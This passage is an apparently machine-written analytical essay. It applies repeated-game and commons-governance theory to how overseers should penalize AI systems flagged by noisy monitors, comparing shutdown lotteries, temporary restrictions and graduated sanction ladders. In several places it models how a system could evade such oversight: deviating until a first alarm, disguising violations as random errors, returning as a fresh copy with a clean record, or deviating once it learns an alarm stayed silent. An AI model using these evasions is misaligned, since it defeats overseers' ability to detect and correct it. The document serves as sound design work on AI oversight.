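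In this model, no rule that keeps the system compliant does better than this one, although it looks strange that the overseer can destroy one system and ignore another with an identical record. The reason comes from 1980s research on cartels.

### The values an overseer can promise

Green and Porter assumed that punishment would take the form of a price war of set length, started when the price fell below a trigger level. In *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (1986), Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti dropped that restriction. They analyzed the payoffs that equilibria can deliver before turning to the strategies.

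The equilibrium value set contains every payoff that some equilibrium gives the players. Each payoff combines what the players get in the present period with a continuation value for each possible signal. Play after any signal is also an equilibrium, so each continuation value must belong to the set too. A set is self-generating if every value in it can be broken down this way using continuation values from the same set, and the equilibrium value set is the largest bounded set with this property. This reduces an infinitely long game to a one-period problem.

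The calculation is short for the running example, where a compliant system and its overseer always receive the same amount and one number describes both payoffs. We start with a guess that is certainly wide enough, all values from 0 to 1. Deterrence requires a loss of 0.219 per alarm, so the best value we can build from this guess is

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × (1 − 0.02 × 0.219) = 0.996.

No value above 0.996 is possible. We repeat the step with 0.996 as the ceiling and get 0.992. After 50 rounds the ceiling is 0.923, and it eventually settles at 0.917. The floor stays at 0 because permanent shutdown is always available. *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring* (2024) gives the general version of this procedure, which ends at the largest set that another round leaves unchanged.

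The values 0 and 0.917 are the extreme points of the set, meaning that neither is an average of two other values in the set. Every value between them is a weighted average of the two. Suppose the overseer wants the system to expect 0.697 after an alarm, which is 0.917 less the required 0.219. The overseer can use a lottery that gives the system 0.917 with probability 0.76 and 0 with probability 0.24. The system's expected value is the same, so its incentives are too. The overseer can replace any other intermediate value in the same way.

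This is called the bang-bang result, after the engineering term for a control that is always either fully on or fully off. For the cartel, Abreu and colleagues found that firms in the best symmetric equilibrium need only two levels of output. The firms keep to one level while the price stays within a certain range and switch to the other when it doesn't. A price war therefore has no set length and ends when the price triggers the switch back. Abreu and colleagues extended the result to asymmetric games in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (1990).

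### Heavy penalties for the strongest evidence

So far, the lottery is only as good as a milder penalty, but severe punishment has an advantage when some alarms are stronger evidence of misconduct than others.

Suppose the monitor grades its alarms. Strong alarms sound in 0.2 percent of compliant periods and 20 percent of deviating ones, a likelihood ratio of 100. Weak alarms sound in 1.8 percent and 30 percent, a ratio of about 17. Together they make up the alarm of the running example. The overseer can penalize both grades alike or ignore the weak ones:

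| | Both grades | Strong alarms only |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a penalty after compliance | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Chance of a penalty after deviation | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Loss per penalty needed to deter g = 2 | 0.219 | 0.532 |
| Expected loss per period from false alarms | 0.0044 | 0.0011 |
| Best value | 0.917 | 0.980 |

The penalty for a strong alarm has to be about 2.4 times as heavy, but a compliant system incurs it only a tenth as often. The overseer should penalize weak alarms only when even permanent shutdown for strong ones does not deter. In this example, that happens at a gain of about 3.6.

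A cartel generally does worse if it punishes a wider range of prices more mildly, because the wider range separates good from bad behaviour less well, as Pearce explained in the survey *Repeated Games* (quoted in the 2010 blog post *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)*). The survey also reports that Porter often found it best for a price war to last forever.

With a continuous suspicion score, extreme penalties become necessary as well as sufficient. If a rule imposes a moderate penalty for every score in some range, the overseer could drop the penalty for the lower half of the range and raise it for the upper half until the rule deters exactly as much as before. Compliant systems would lose less because higher scores are stronger evidence. The overseer could then repeat this with the upper half until no moderate penalty remained. Abreu and colleagues proved a general version in 1990, showing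 that under certain conditions, the continuation value in an efficient equilibrium must be an extreme point after every history.

An alarm that either sounds or doesn't cannot be split like this. *Bang-bang rewards* (2010) quotes Pearce's explanation that the necessity result therefore fails when signals are discrete. The overseer in the running example may use extreme values but doesn't have to.

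### The least that false alarms can cost

How much value must any rule lose to false alarms? The answer follows from the inequality behind the proof that no milder rule deters a larger gain than shutdown. With M as the highest value that a rule gives a compliant system and D as the smallest loss per alarm that deters, the inequality is

M ≤ (1 − d) + d × (M − p × D),

which rearranges to

1 − M ≥ d × p × D / (1 − d).

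By the incentive condition,

D = (1 − d) × g / [d × (q − p)].

Putting this value of D into the line before, we get

1 − M ≥ p × g / (q − p) = g / (L − 1).

Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce published this formula for partnerships in 1991. Wolitzky derives it for two partners who would each get 2 if the signal were perfect and who gain 1 by shirking. The most they can both get is 2 − 1/(L − 1).

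In the running example, the minimum loss is 2/24, or 8.3 percent, so the best value, M, is 0.917. Randomized shutdown achieves this because the system stays at M after a period without an alarm, and an alarm reduces its expected value by exactly the 0.219 needed for deterrence. The probability of shutdown after an alarm must therefore be 0.219/0.917, or about 24 percent.

If we read d as the chance that the deployment continues, the 8.3 percent means that the overseer shuts down one compliant system in twelve over a false alarm before its deployment would have ended for an unrelated reason. That share rises to more than one in four when the overseer shuts down after every alarm.

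The proof applies to rules of any form, including those that count alarms, lengthen the penalty each time or cancel old alarms after good behaviour, provided that the system sees each alarm as it sounds and the rule keeps it compliant whatever its record of alarms. No such rule can give this system more than 0.917. Shutdown after every alarm is the lottery with a probability of 1, and it becomes the best rule when the gain is about 6.6. At that gain, the minimum loss is 27.5 percent, which equals the loss under that rule.

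### Why patience does not help

The discount factor cancels out of the formula. More patience changes the lottery but not its value:

| Discount factor d | Chance of shutdown after an alarm | Restriction of equal value | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 51 percent | 6.7 periods | 0.917 |
| 0.95 | 24 percent | 5.3 periods | 0.917 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 percent | 4.7 periods | 0.917 |
| 0.999 | 0.46 percent | 4.6 periods | 0.917 |

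A more patient system has more to lose from shutdown, so the overseer can deter it with a smaller chance of shutdown. But each shutdown also destroys more value, and the two effects offset each other exactly, leaving the expected loss from shutdowns unchanged. To reduce that loss, the overseer needs an alarm with a higher likelihood ratio or a system with less to gain from misbehaving.

This is a large improvement on shutdown after every alarm, whose value falls to 0.048 at d = 0.999. It is still disappointing, because in this model the two sides never end up close to the full value of 1, even over a very long relationship, where one might expect the noise to average out.

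### A lottery and a suspension of equal value

The restriction lengths in the table follow from an equivalence that Wolitzky points out. Instead of imposing a 24 percent chance of losing the whole future, the overseer can take away 24 percent of the discounted future for certain. At d = 0.95, the next 5.33 periods make up that share, since 1 − 0.95^5.33 is about 0.24. "Bang-bang" punishment therefore doesn't require the overseer ever to shut anything down.

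Under a fixed suspension, the system's continuation value drops to 0.697 after the alarm and climbs back to 0.917 as the date of return approaches. Because the value passes through levels that the lottery skips, a fixed suspension is not strictly a bang-bang scheme. It deters as well as the lottery, however, because the system's expected value right after the alarm is the same under both.

If suspensions must last a whole number of periods, the six-period rule falls 0.8 percentage points short of the best value. An overseer can recover the difference with a lottery that has much lower stakes, imposing six periods after a randomly chosen third of alarms and five after the rest.

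The equivalence holds only if the overseer knows d. Suppose it assumes 0.95 when the true figure is 0.99, because the deployment is likely to last 100 periods rather than 20. A 24 percent chance of shutdown then destroys far more than deterrence requires, and the value falls to 0.679. A six-period restriction still lasts six periods, and the value is 0.896. If the true figure is 0.90, neither rule deters enough, but the restriction comes close. Deterrence requires the system to lose 0.463 from an alarm, and it loses 0.432 under the restriction but only 0.229 under the chance of shutdown. Most overseers are unsure how long the deployment will last, so they have good reason to choose the restriction.

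### What the result depends on

The value set has only two extreme points because the system and the overseer gain and lose together, so their values move along one line. If their interests can diverge, or if there are several systems, the set may be an area or a solid with infinitely many extreme points. A disc, for example, has one at every point on its edge. The bang-bang theorem still holds in these cases, but it is much less useful for deciding what the overseer should do.

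Confining continuation values to one line can also make cooperation harder to sustain. An overseer may have many copies of a system, with an alarm for each, and either keep all of them running or shut them all down. Its best policy is then to count alarms and shut down every copy when there are too many. One copy's deviation rarely changes whether the count is too high, so each copy has little reason to comply. Wolitzky presents a theorem that nobody in a large group of this kind cooperates unless the players' horizon grows almost exponentially with the size of the group. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) also find that cooperation in large groups requires much stricter conditions when all continuation values must lie on one line. An overseer who restricts copies individually avoids this problem.

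**Both sides can see the result of the lottery.** Game theorists call this public randomization. Without it, an overseer with a plain alarm cannot always use only extreme values, and may have to settle for something like the 0.909 of the six-period restriction. An overseer with a continuous score can still use only extreme values, because small variations in the score can serve as the lottery.

A private coin is a poor substitute. An overseer that has not bound itself in advance will follow the coin only if shutdown and continued operation are worth the same to it, and in the running example they are worth 0 and 0.917. Such ties tend to be fragile even where they occur. Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, study equilibria that hold at every discount factor close enough to 1. They find that without public randomization, players in such an equilibrium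 generically do not randomize their actions, unless they are repeating an equilibrium of the one-period game.

**The system sees each alarm before it next acts.** Each period's alarm then has to deter that period's deviation by itself. An overseer can do better by keeping results secret for a while. Suppose it reveals them every two periods and punishes only if the alarm sounded in both. A compliant system is then punished in one block out of 2,500. Deterring a single deviation takes a penalty worth a little over 200 periods of operation, which is available at d = 0.999, and the loss from false alarms falls by half, to about 4.2 percent. At d = 0.95 a system never has more than 20 periods' worth to lose, so the scheme is impossible. Patience helps here, but secrecy is essential because a system that learned after one period that the alarm had stayed silent could deviate safely in the next.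 The interval between checks also matters, because it can change the likelihood ratio of a single check.

**Punishment destroys value.** Suppose the system could pay the overseer a fine after each alarm. A fine worth 4.17 periods of operation would deter a gain of 2, since 0.48 × 4.17 = 2. A compliant system would pay an average of 0.02 × 4.17, or 0.083, per period, which equals the minimum loss from false alarms. But the overseer would receive the money and could return the same amount as a fixed allowance each period, so neither side would lose anything. Wolitzky gives the same construction for two partners with separate signals, where cooperation ends for good if either refuses to pay.

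Some real cartels may have worked this way. In *Collusion under Monitoring of Sales*, Harrington and Skrzypacz (2004) model an industry in which firms can see each other's sales but not prices, as in the price-fixing cartels for lysine and vitamins. Punishments that hit every firm equally cannot sustain any collusion in their model, but firms can collude if those that exceed their sales quotas compensate those that fall short. Harrington and Skrzypacz suggest that cartels could make these payments through sales to one another.

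It is unclear what an AI system could give up as a penalty. An overseer of several systems might move work from one that sets off an alarm to another, with little loss of total output. This requires alarms that identify which system deviated. If two systems shared one alarm and the overseer always responded to it by moving work from the first to the second, the second would gain by setting it off.

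### Arbitrary treatment of equally innocent systems

Suppose a hundred compliant systems each set off one false alarm. Under the lottery, the overseer destroys about 24 of them and leaves the rest alone, and nothing they did explains the difference. Many people would object to this even if they accepted that some innocent systems must bear a penalty.

A defender of the lottery can reply that every rule that responds to false alarms punishes compliant systems by chance. If every alarm leads to shutdown, random error in the monitor determines which compliant systems survive, and over three times as many are destroyed as under the lottery. The lottery also exposes every compliant system to the same risk in advance. This is a good answer to someone who would otherwise shut systems down after every alarm.

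The case for a shutdown lottery fails when the alternative is temporary restriction, which imposes the same expected loss and treats every alarm alike. If the alarm is plain and the overseer can suspend the system, the lottery has no benefit that offsets its arbitrariness. It is also riskier, because an operator with a single important system would face a one-in-twelve chance of losing it early, whereas a restriction would reduce the system's work by a fairly predictable 8 or 9 percent.

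The lottery makes more sense where suspension is impractical. Some services would lose their users if they stopped and restarted every 50 periods, and some systems can still do harm while suspended. The lottery also better suits an overseer with hundreds of interchangeable systems, who can replace the few it destroys and predict fairly well how many that will be.

Graded evidence weakens the objection, because an overseer that reserves the heaviest penalty for the highest scores treats systems differently only when their records differ. The systems may all be innocent, but the overseer has a reason for the difference other than a random draw. That defence depends on the scores ranking systems accurately. If an unusual but harmless task produces the highest scores, the maximal penalty will fall on whichever systems do that task.

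## The case for graduated sanctions

The fixed restriction and the shutdown lottery treat a system's twentieth alarm the same as its first. Graduated sanctions take the system's record into account, so the penalties grow if the alarms continue.

### A few pennies for stealing water

The best-known evidence for this approach comes from people who share pastures, forests and irrigation canals. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) studied communities that had managed such resources for centuries. She identified eight features they tend to share, one of which is that rule-breakers usually get a mild penalty at first and heavier ones for repeated or serious offences.

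In the Spanish town of Castellón, farmers took turns drawing water from the canals, and a farmer with dying crops might be tempted to take some early. Guards patrolled the canals. The books of fines survive for 1443 and 1486, and each lists between 400 and 500 fines. Officials could have imposed large fines, but they usually charged "a few pennies", depending on the offence, the state of the economy and probably what the farmer could afford. Even so, Ostrom estimates only about 200 recorded thefts in a year with 25,000 opportunities, a rate of 0.8 percent. The guards must have missed some thefts, but she points out that compliance would still be remarkable if the true rate were four times as high. Two-thirds of the farmers fined in a year appear only once in that year's book.

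Japanese villages that shared mountain land had more levels of sanction. Detectives patrolled on horseback, and an occasional offender could settle by giving the detective cash or sake. In more serious cases the village confiscated tools and horses until the offender paid a fine, and the most severe penalties were ostracism and banishment. One detective came upon thirty villagers, including heads of leading households, cutting poles before the official opening day. They believed the headman had set the date too late to save their vegetables, and their penalty was a donation to the village school.

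Fines this small should not deter anybody who simply weighs gains against losses. In a chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), Ostrom wrote that the finding had puzzled her because the economics of crime had taught her that the expected penalty must exceed the gain. She explained that most people will follow a burdensome rule as long as they believe that most others follow it too. A farmer who pays a small fine learns that the guards are watching and can infer that his neighbours probably aren't getting away with theft either. A heavy fine might only make him resentful, especially if he broke the rule by mistake or in desperation.

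Ostrom also considered the grim trigger and found that it described no case she had read about or observed. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in one Japanese village secretly took wood from the commons. Inspectors who saw this kept quiet, because they sympathized and expected the trouble to pass. The villagers tried to limit what they took, and the commons survived.

Only part of this applies to the running example. A farmer cares what his neighbours do, while the system in the model weighs only its own gain and loss. An AI monitor can also sound an alarm when nothing has happened, whereas the guard in Castellón normally knew that the farmer had taken the water, and any doubt was about his excuse.

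### What later reviews of the evidence found

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 studies that bore on Ostrom's principles and coded 77 individual cases from them. Only 36 of the cases contained enough information to judge both the sanctions and the outcome:

| | Successful management | Failure |
|---|---|---|
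| Graduated sanctions present | 13 | 7 |
| Graduated sanctions absent | 4 | 12 |

Communities with graduated sanctions succeeded 65 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those without them. If sanctions and success were unrelated, an association this strong would arise about 2 percent of the time. Cox and colleagues call the principle "moderately well supported", and some other principles had stronger support. The principle that monitors should be users of the resource, or accountable to the users, matched the outcome in 35 of 38 cases.

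The table is weaker evidence on whether first penalties should be mild or severe than it may seem, because a community without graduated sanctions may have punished every offence harshly or punished nobody. If most of the communities that failed punished nobody, the cases support having sanctions rather than graduating them. One study in the review compared three forest communities in the Indian state of Maharashtra. All three had a graduated scheme on paper, but only the successful one enforced it strictly.

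The longest historical record gives graduated sanctions less support. In *Taking sanctioning seriously*, De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021) analysed the rules of 24 commons in the Netherlands, England and Spain, each with records covering at least 180 years. They conclude that graduated sanctions mattered less than Ostrom had suggested, and that commoners reserved them mainly for immediate threats to the resource. Commoners who could govern themselves used fewer sanctions of any kind. One possible reason is the effort and expense of pursuing offenders who do not pay their fines, perhaps all the way to court.

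De Moor and colleagues acknowledge that the archives contain only formal rules. Informal penalties, such as a quiet word from a neighbour or a cup of sake for the detective, would not appear in them, so the study could easily miss the mildest sanctions.

### What an overseer can learn from a record

Economists have other reasons for taking the record into account that do not depend on neighbours or resentment, and one is statistical. In ten periods, a compliant system has an 18 percent chance of setting off at least one alarm but a 1.6 percent chance of setting off two or more. A system that deviates in every period has a 99 percent chance of setting off at least two. An overseer who waits for the second alarm therefore punishes about one-eleventh as many compliant systems and still catches nearly all persistent offenders.

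Rubinstein's policy for the driver with the unlit headlight relies on this. The authorities punish a driver only when his record is clearly worse than bad luck could explain. If neither side discounts the future, this policy can deter deliberate offences while hardly ever punishing careful drivers.

Radner (1985) uses a similar idea, the review strategy, for a principal and an agent. The principal adds up the outcomes over a long review period. If the total falls too far short of what honest effort should produce, a penalty phase follows, and then a new review starts with a clean record.

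Suppose the overseer in the running example reviews 1,000 periods at a time. A compliant system sets off 20 alarms on average, and fewer than one such system in 300 sets off more than 33. If the overseer tolerates up to 33 alarms, false alarms will rarely lead it to penalize a compliant system.

This does not contradict the previous section, where false alarms caused a loss of at least 8.3 percent however patient the system was. That minimum applies to rules that keep the system compliant after every record, which a review does not do. A deviation adds 0.48 alarms on average, so the 13 spare alarms leave room for about 27 deviations before the expected total reaches the review's limit. A cautious system would stop earlier, but it would still deviate. With the same statistical margin, a review of 100,000 periods leaves room for about 277 deviations, a much smaller share of the periods.

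A review can therefore bring false punishment close to zero if the overseer can tolerate occasional deviations. An employer, for example, can usually accept a good employee slacking off now and then. An overseer who fears that a single deviation could be disastrous cannot use this argument.

### Sparing those wrongly accused

Most legal systems punish repeat offenders more severely, and economists long struggled to explain why this should be efficient. In 2000, C. Y. Cyrus Chu, Sheng-cheng Hu and Ting-yuan Huang offered an explanation based on wrongful convictions. A legal system that gives every conviction the same penalty could lower the penalty for the first and raise it for the second, so that a habitual offender expects the same total as before. This would not weaken deterrence, and innocent people would bear less punishment on average because they are rarely wrongly convicted twice.

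The argument works because guilty people tend to offend again. But a system that deviates once and then complies is no more likely than an innocent one to set off a second alarm. Moving part of the penalty to the second alarm therefore does not distinguish between the two, which limits what graduated sanctions can achieve in the running example.

### Something left to lose

George Stigler made a different case for graduated sanctions in 1970. If the law punishes a small theft as harshly as a large one, a thief may as well commit the large one. Penalties should therefore leave the offender a reason not to do something worse, a principle economists call marginal deterrence.

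Suppose the system has one opportunity to deviate, and a minor deviation is worth 7 periods of operation while a major one is worth 9. If any alarm leads to permanent shutdown, the expected loss is about 6.6 periods for either deviation, so both are profitable and the system chooses the major one. Now suppose the overseer can distinguish the two, and restricts the system for six periods after an alarm for a minor deviation but shuts it down after an alarm for a major one. If all false alarms look like minor deviations, the expected loss is about 2.2 periods for the minor deviation and 8.5 for the major one. The system now gains about 4.8 periods from the minor deviation and only 0.5 from the major one, so it chooses the minor one.

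Delay creates the same problem. If an overseer takes several periods to act on an alarm that guarantees shutdown, the system has no reason to comply in the meantime. Under graduated sanctions, a system that has faced only the milder penalties still has most of its future to lose, so it has a reason to comply.

### Shrinking a firm instead of closing it

The most developed mathematical case for gradual penalties concerns accidents. In 2010 Bruno Biais, Thomas Mariotti, Jean-Charles Rochet and Stéphane Villeneuve analysed a firm whose manager can make large losses less frequent by taking care. The owner can see the losses but not how much care the manager takes, and the most the manager can lose is future pay. In the best contract, the owner suspends the manager's pay after a loss, also stops investing after further losses, and shrinks the firm if losses accumulate.

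Downsizing a firm restores incentives when its manager has little left to lose. Carelessness saves the manager less in a smaller firm, so a smaller threat is enough to deter it. An overseer could do the same by reducing an AI system's permissions. A system whose remaining value is 0.12 cannot lose the 0.219 needed to deter a gain of 2. If the overseer halves the gain by withdrawing the permissions that are most tempting to misuse, the loss needed falls to 0.11, which is within the system's remaining value.

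The early steps of this contract only withhold the manager's pay. The owner keeps that money, so a run of bad luck destroys little value until it is long enough to shrink the firm. The overseer in the running example has no pay to withhold, so its penalties reduce useful operation from the first step.

### Two strikes in the running example

Consider the simplest ladder. The overseer does nothing at the first alarm except record it, and shuts the system down at the second. A system with one alarm on its record is then in the same position as under the grim trigger, with a value of 0.725. For a system with a clean record,

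V = 0.05 + 0.95 × (0.98 × V + 0.02 × 0.725),

which gives V = 0.924. This is better than the supposed maximum of 0.917, but the figure assumes that the system complies. The first alarm lowers its value from 0.924 to 0.725, a loss of 0.200 before rounding, and deterrence requires 0.219. The system will therefore deviate in every period until the first alarm sounds, which takes two periods on average, and then comply. That plan is worth 0.941 to it.

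The overseer can repair the rule by adding one period of restriction after the first alarm:

| | Warning only at the first alarm | One period of restriction at the first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Value right after the first alarm | 0.725 | 0.95 × 0.725 = 0.688 |
| Value with a clean record | 0.924, if the system complied | 0.914 |
| Loss from the first alarm | 0.200 | 0.226 |
| Loss needed to deter | 0.219 | 0.219 |
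| Loss from the second alarm | 0.725 | 0.725 |

The repaired rule deters deviation both before and after the first alarm. Its value of 0.914 is slightly better than the 0.909 of the flat six-period restriction and slightly worse than the lottery's 0.917.

We might expect it to do much worse, because the second alarm carries over three times the penalty that deterrence requires. But the earlier calculation of the least that false alarms can cost applies here too. In the running example, it gives a compliant system with a clean record a value of

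V = 1 − 0.38 × loss from the first alarm.

The response to later alarms affects V only through that loss. A harsher second step makes a first alarm more worrying, so the first restriction can be shorter.

No ladder can exceed 0.917, because the loss from the first alarm must be at least 0.219. The one-period restriction causes slightly more loss than this minimum. If the overseer imposed the restriction after only a randomly chosen three-quarters of first alarms, the ladder would also reach 0.917.

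### Records that never expire

Under the two-strike rule, a compliant system works for 50 periods on average before its first false alarm and another 50 before its second, and then the overseer shuts it down. Allowing more alarms only postpones the shutdown. If alarms are never removed from the record, even a system that never deviates will eventually reach any fixed limit by chance.

How many alarms an overseer can allow depends on patience. Suppose it does nothing but count, and shuts the system down at the last alarm. Each earlier alarm still costs the system something because it brings shutdown closer. The table shows the highest limit that deters a gain of 2:

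| Discount factor d | Alarm at which shutdown follows | Average periods of operation before wrongful shutdown | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1st | 50 | 0.847 |
| 0.95 | 1st | 50 | 0.725 |
| 0.99 | 6th | 300 | 0.914 |
| 0.999 | 50th | 2,500 | 0.913 |

At d = 0.99, the system loses the equivalent of about 4.3 periods of operation at the first alarm, although nothing visible happens. It loses about 22 at the fifth and about 34 at the sixth. Simply counting alarms is therefore already a graduated sanction, and for patient systems it comes close to the best possible value. For less patient systems, shutdown after several alarms is too far off to matter, so the overseer needs some immediate penalty.

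The average in the third column doesn't account for other reasons a deployment might end. At d = 0.999, deployments last 1,000 periods on average, so most end before the fiftieth alarm. But an overseer who hopes to run one system indefinitely will eventually lose it.

The obvious remedy is to let old alarms lapse. Suppose the overseer restricts the system for two periods after a first alarm and then puts it on probation for twenty. Another alarm during probation means shutdown, while twenty quiet periods clear the record. At d = 0.95, this rule deters noncompliance whatever the system's record and has a value of 0.916. If nothing else ends its deployment, a compliant system now lasts a little over 200 periods on average instead of about 100. It is still shut down eventually, because sooner or later a false alarm will occur during probation.

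Only graduated sanctions that never end in shutdown avoid this. The overseer could restrict the system for three periods after one alarm and for 21 after the next, and then clear the record. The value is again 0.916, and no system is permanently shut down. But a system that deviates at every opportunity would also stay in use, repeating the same two restrictions indefinitely.

### When the overseer misjudges the gain

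In the model, a compliant system does almost no better under graduated sanctions than under a well-chosen flat restriction. Graduated sanctions have a clearer advantage when the overseer underestimates how much a system gains by deviating.

In the earlier case, the overseer assumes a gain of 2 but a deviation is worth 3, so the flat six-period restriction never stops the system from deviating. Under the two-strike rule with one period of restriction, the system also deviates at first, because deterring a gain of 3 takes a loss of 0.329 and a system that otherwise complies loses only 0.226 from the first alarm. After that alarm, it stands to lose 0.725, so it stops deviating. The overseer suffers two deviations on average instead of an endless series, and the same holds for any gain up to about 6.6. Above that, the system keeps deviating and the overseer shuts it down after an average of four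 periods of operation.

Graduated sanctions begin with the penalty that suits the overseer's best guess and move to a heavier one if that guess appears to be wrong. The drawback is that deviations can happen before the first alarm. If one of these deviations could do irreversible harm, the overseer should start with the heavier penalty.

### Ladders proposed for AI agents

Several researchers have recently proposed sanction ladders for AI agents, often citing Ostrom. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, treats her principles as a way for a firm to align AI agents with its goals. The position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* argues that groups of agents need proportional, reversible sanctions, not simply more punishment. The more detailed proposals differ in how they handle mistaken alarms.

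Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, describe three ladders of sanctions. The shortest is a temporary restriction, which suspends an agent after a violation and later reinstates it. The next adds a warning with closer monitoring, and the longest adds a fine between the warning and the suspension. All three let agents return to good standing. Extra steps allow finer distinctions but are harder to set up, because the number of settings rises from about three to nine to at least 18. Pierucci and colleagues recognize that some agents may find violations worthwhile despite an occasional suspension, and that a gradual response can be too slow where harm is irreversible.

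Their proof of deterrence assumes that a sanction follows every deviation and never follows compliance. Under that assumption, as under perfect monitoring, there is no reason to prefer graduated sanctions to immediate permanent shutdown.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put the four-step version into practice in a companion paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI*. They simulate markets in which AI agents run competing firms and may divide the products between them. A program checks quantities, prices and market shares for signs of collusion and moves firms up the ladder from active to warned, fined and suspended. Warnings and suspensions expire, and a fined firm can earn its way back. The ladder reduced collusion in trials that a later section describes.

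The paper's condition for deterrence accounts for missed violations but not for false alarms. In the notation used here, it requires q times the sanction to be at least as large as the gain. As with Liu's condition, the sanction should be multiplied by q − p instead. The difference is small for the running example's alarm, where the formula gives a sanction worth 4 periods and deterrence requires 4.17. If the false-alarm rate were 25 percent, the formula would still give 4, but deterrence would require 8.

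*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) pays more attention to innocent errors. It proposes a ladder of sanctions for AI agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base, from warnings through rate limits and suspended privileges to bans. An agent that seems to be malfunctioning goes into quarantine, where its votes count for less and its contributions wait in a low-priority queue, but it does not get a strike. If nobody repairs it within a set time, it moves to the ordinary ladder. The protocol treats random errors as a sign of malfunction and systematic bias as a sign of bad intent. A capable agent could exploit this by making its violations look random, although the repair deadline limits how long this would work.

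Johnson also says that the window over which violations count toward escalation should be wide enough that sporadic errors are unlikely to trigger it. With a fixed number of strikes, a wider window has the opposite effect. A compliant system in the running example has less than a one in 1,000 chance of three false alarms in ten periods, but a 32 percent chance in a hundred. To keep sporadic errors from triggering escalation, the number of strikes required has to rise as the window widens. Johnson's simulation never used the sanctions, so it provides no evidence on this point.

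Johnson also points out that many agents remember nothing between sessions. Under the two-strike rule, about five-sixths of the loss from a first alarm comes from the increased risk of shutdown later, and an agent that doesn't know its record cannot respond to that risk. Johnson's protocol therefore lets agents and their operators look up their standing, and relies on enforced restrictions to contain agents that never check.

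Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, propose three levels of exclusion for agents that collude. An agent first loses access to valuable transactions, then is suspended for a fixed time, and is finally banned permanently. Penalties can rise with repeated violations or with the monitor's confidence, so a single well-supported finding could justify a severe penalty. This agrees with the earlier result that the strongest evidence should carry the heaviest penalty. They also warn that it is hard to establish which agent caused a collusive outcome, and that harsh sanctions could discourage legitimate cooperation.

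Idowu and colleagues also see a problem in how easily developers can copy or slightly modify an agent. If a new version starts with a clean record, the upper steps of the ladder never apply. In the running example, a system that could return in this way after its one-period restriction would lose only about 0.049 from an alarm, less than a quarter of the loss needed for deterrence. A ladder therefore needs a rule about which changes make an agent a new one, and they regard that as an open question.

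## How the false-alarm rate changes the best rule

Nearly all the comparisons so far used an alarm that sounds in 2 percent of compliant periods. Measured false-alarm rates for AI monitors range from under 0.5 percent to more than 33 percent, and the best rule depends heavily on the rate.

The table varies only p and keeps the rest of the running example fixed, including the detection rate of 0.5. It therefore compares better and worse monitors rather than different cutoffs on one monitor, since moving the cutoff would change both p and q.

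| False-alarm rate p | Likelihood ratio L | Loss per alarm needed to deter g = 2 | Best value | Value under permanent shutdown | Shortest restriction that deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 500 | 0.211 | 0.996 | 0.981 | 5 periods |
| 0.02 | 25 | 0.219 | 0.917 | 0.725 | 6 periods |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.234 | 0.778 | 0.513 | 7 periods |
| 0.10 | 5 | 0.263 | 0.500 | 0.345 | 15 periods |
| 0.12 | 4.2 | 0.277 | 0.368 | 0.305 | 28 periods |
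| 0.13 | 3.8 | 0.285 | 0.297 | 0.288 | 62 periods |

The best value is 1 − g/(L − 1), the most that any rule can achieve if it responds to each alarm as it occurs. Permanent shutdown comes close to this value at both ends of the table. At p = 0.001, false alarms are so rare that shutdown wastes only 1.5 percentage points more than the best rule, which an overseer might accept for simplicity. At p = 0.13, almost no milder sanction deters. The choice of rule matters most in between, and at p = 0.05 the wrong choice loses about a quarter of the value of full operation.

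### Why a noisier alarm needs a longer punishment

The last column shows the opposite of what most people would expect. For two reasons, a gentler response would not deter, even though it seems fair when an alarm is often wrong.

First, a noisier alarm distinguishes less well between compliance and deviation. As p rises from 0.001 to 0.10, the difference q − p shrinks from 0.499 to 0.40, so the loss after each alarm has to be somewhat larger. This effect is small, and if it were the only one, six periods of restriction would still be enough at p = 0.10.

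The other nine periods come from a feedback loop. When false alarms are frequent, a system in normal operation will on average spend much of its future under restriction anyway, so it loses less by being taken out of service. The overseer has to lengthen the restriction to make up for this, which further lowers the value of normal operation and requires an even longer restriction. At p = 0.10, the restriction length settles at 15 periods. A system that always complies then works for an average of ten periods before sitting idle for 15.

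When the false-alarm rate p reaches about 0.132, no sanction of finite length deters, and only permanent shutdown does. Above that rate, no rule based on single-period alarms works. The limit is only slightly higher for a more patient system. Even when the system hardly discounts the future, deterrence requires a likelihood ratio of at least 1 + g, or 3, which puts the limit at p = 0.167.

Well before that point, deterrence may not be worth the operation it sacrifices. At p = 0.10, the best rule loses half the value of operation. If a deviation does less harm than half the value of a period of normal operation, the overseer would do better to ignore the alarm and tolerate deviations. At p = 0.02, that would make sense only if the harm were less than about a twelfth of a period's value. An overseer who cannot tolerate deviations can still reduce the loss by withdrawing the permissions that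 make them tempting. Halving the gain from deviating halves the minimum loss, from 50 to 25 percent at p = 0.10.

### A limit that covers every way of using the evidence

An overseer doesn't have to answer each alarm as it sounds, so it is natural to ask what the noise itself rules out. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, proved a limit that holds for any repeated game with noisy signals, whoever sees them:

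deviation gain ≤ √[d/(1 − d) × detectability × payoff variance].

Detectability measures how far a deviation shifts the distribution of signals. For an alarm that either sounds or doesn't, it is

(q − p)² / [p × (1 − p)],

which is about 249 at p = 0.001, 11.8 at p = 0.02 and 1.8 at p = 0.10. The payoff variance measures how much the system's payoff differs from one period to the next when it follows the rules. If it always got the same payoff, no reward or penalty could ever depend on the alarm.

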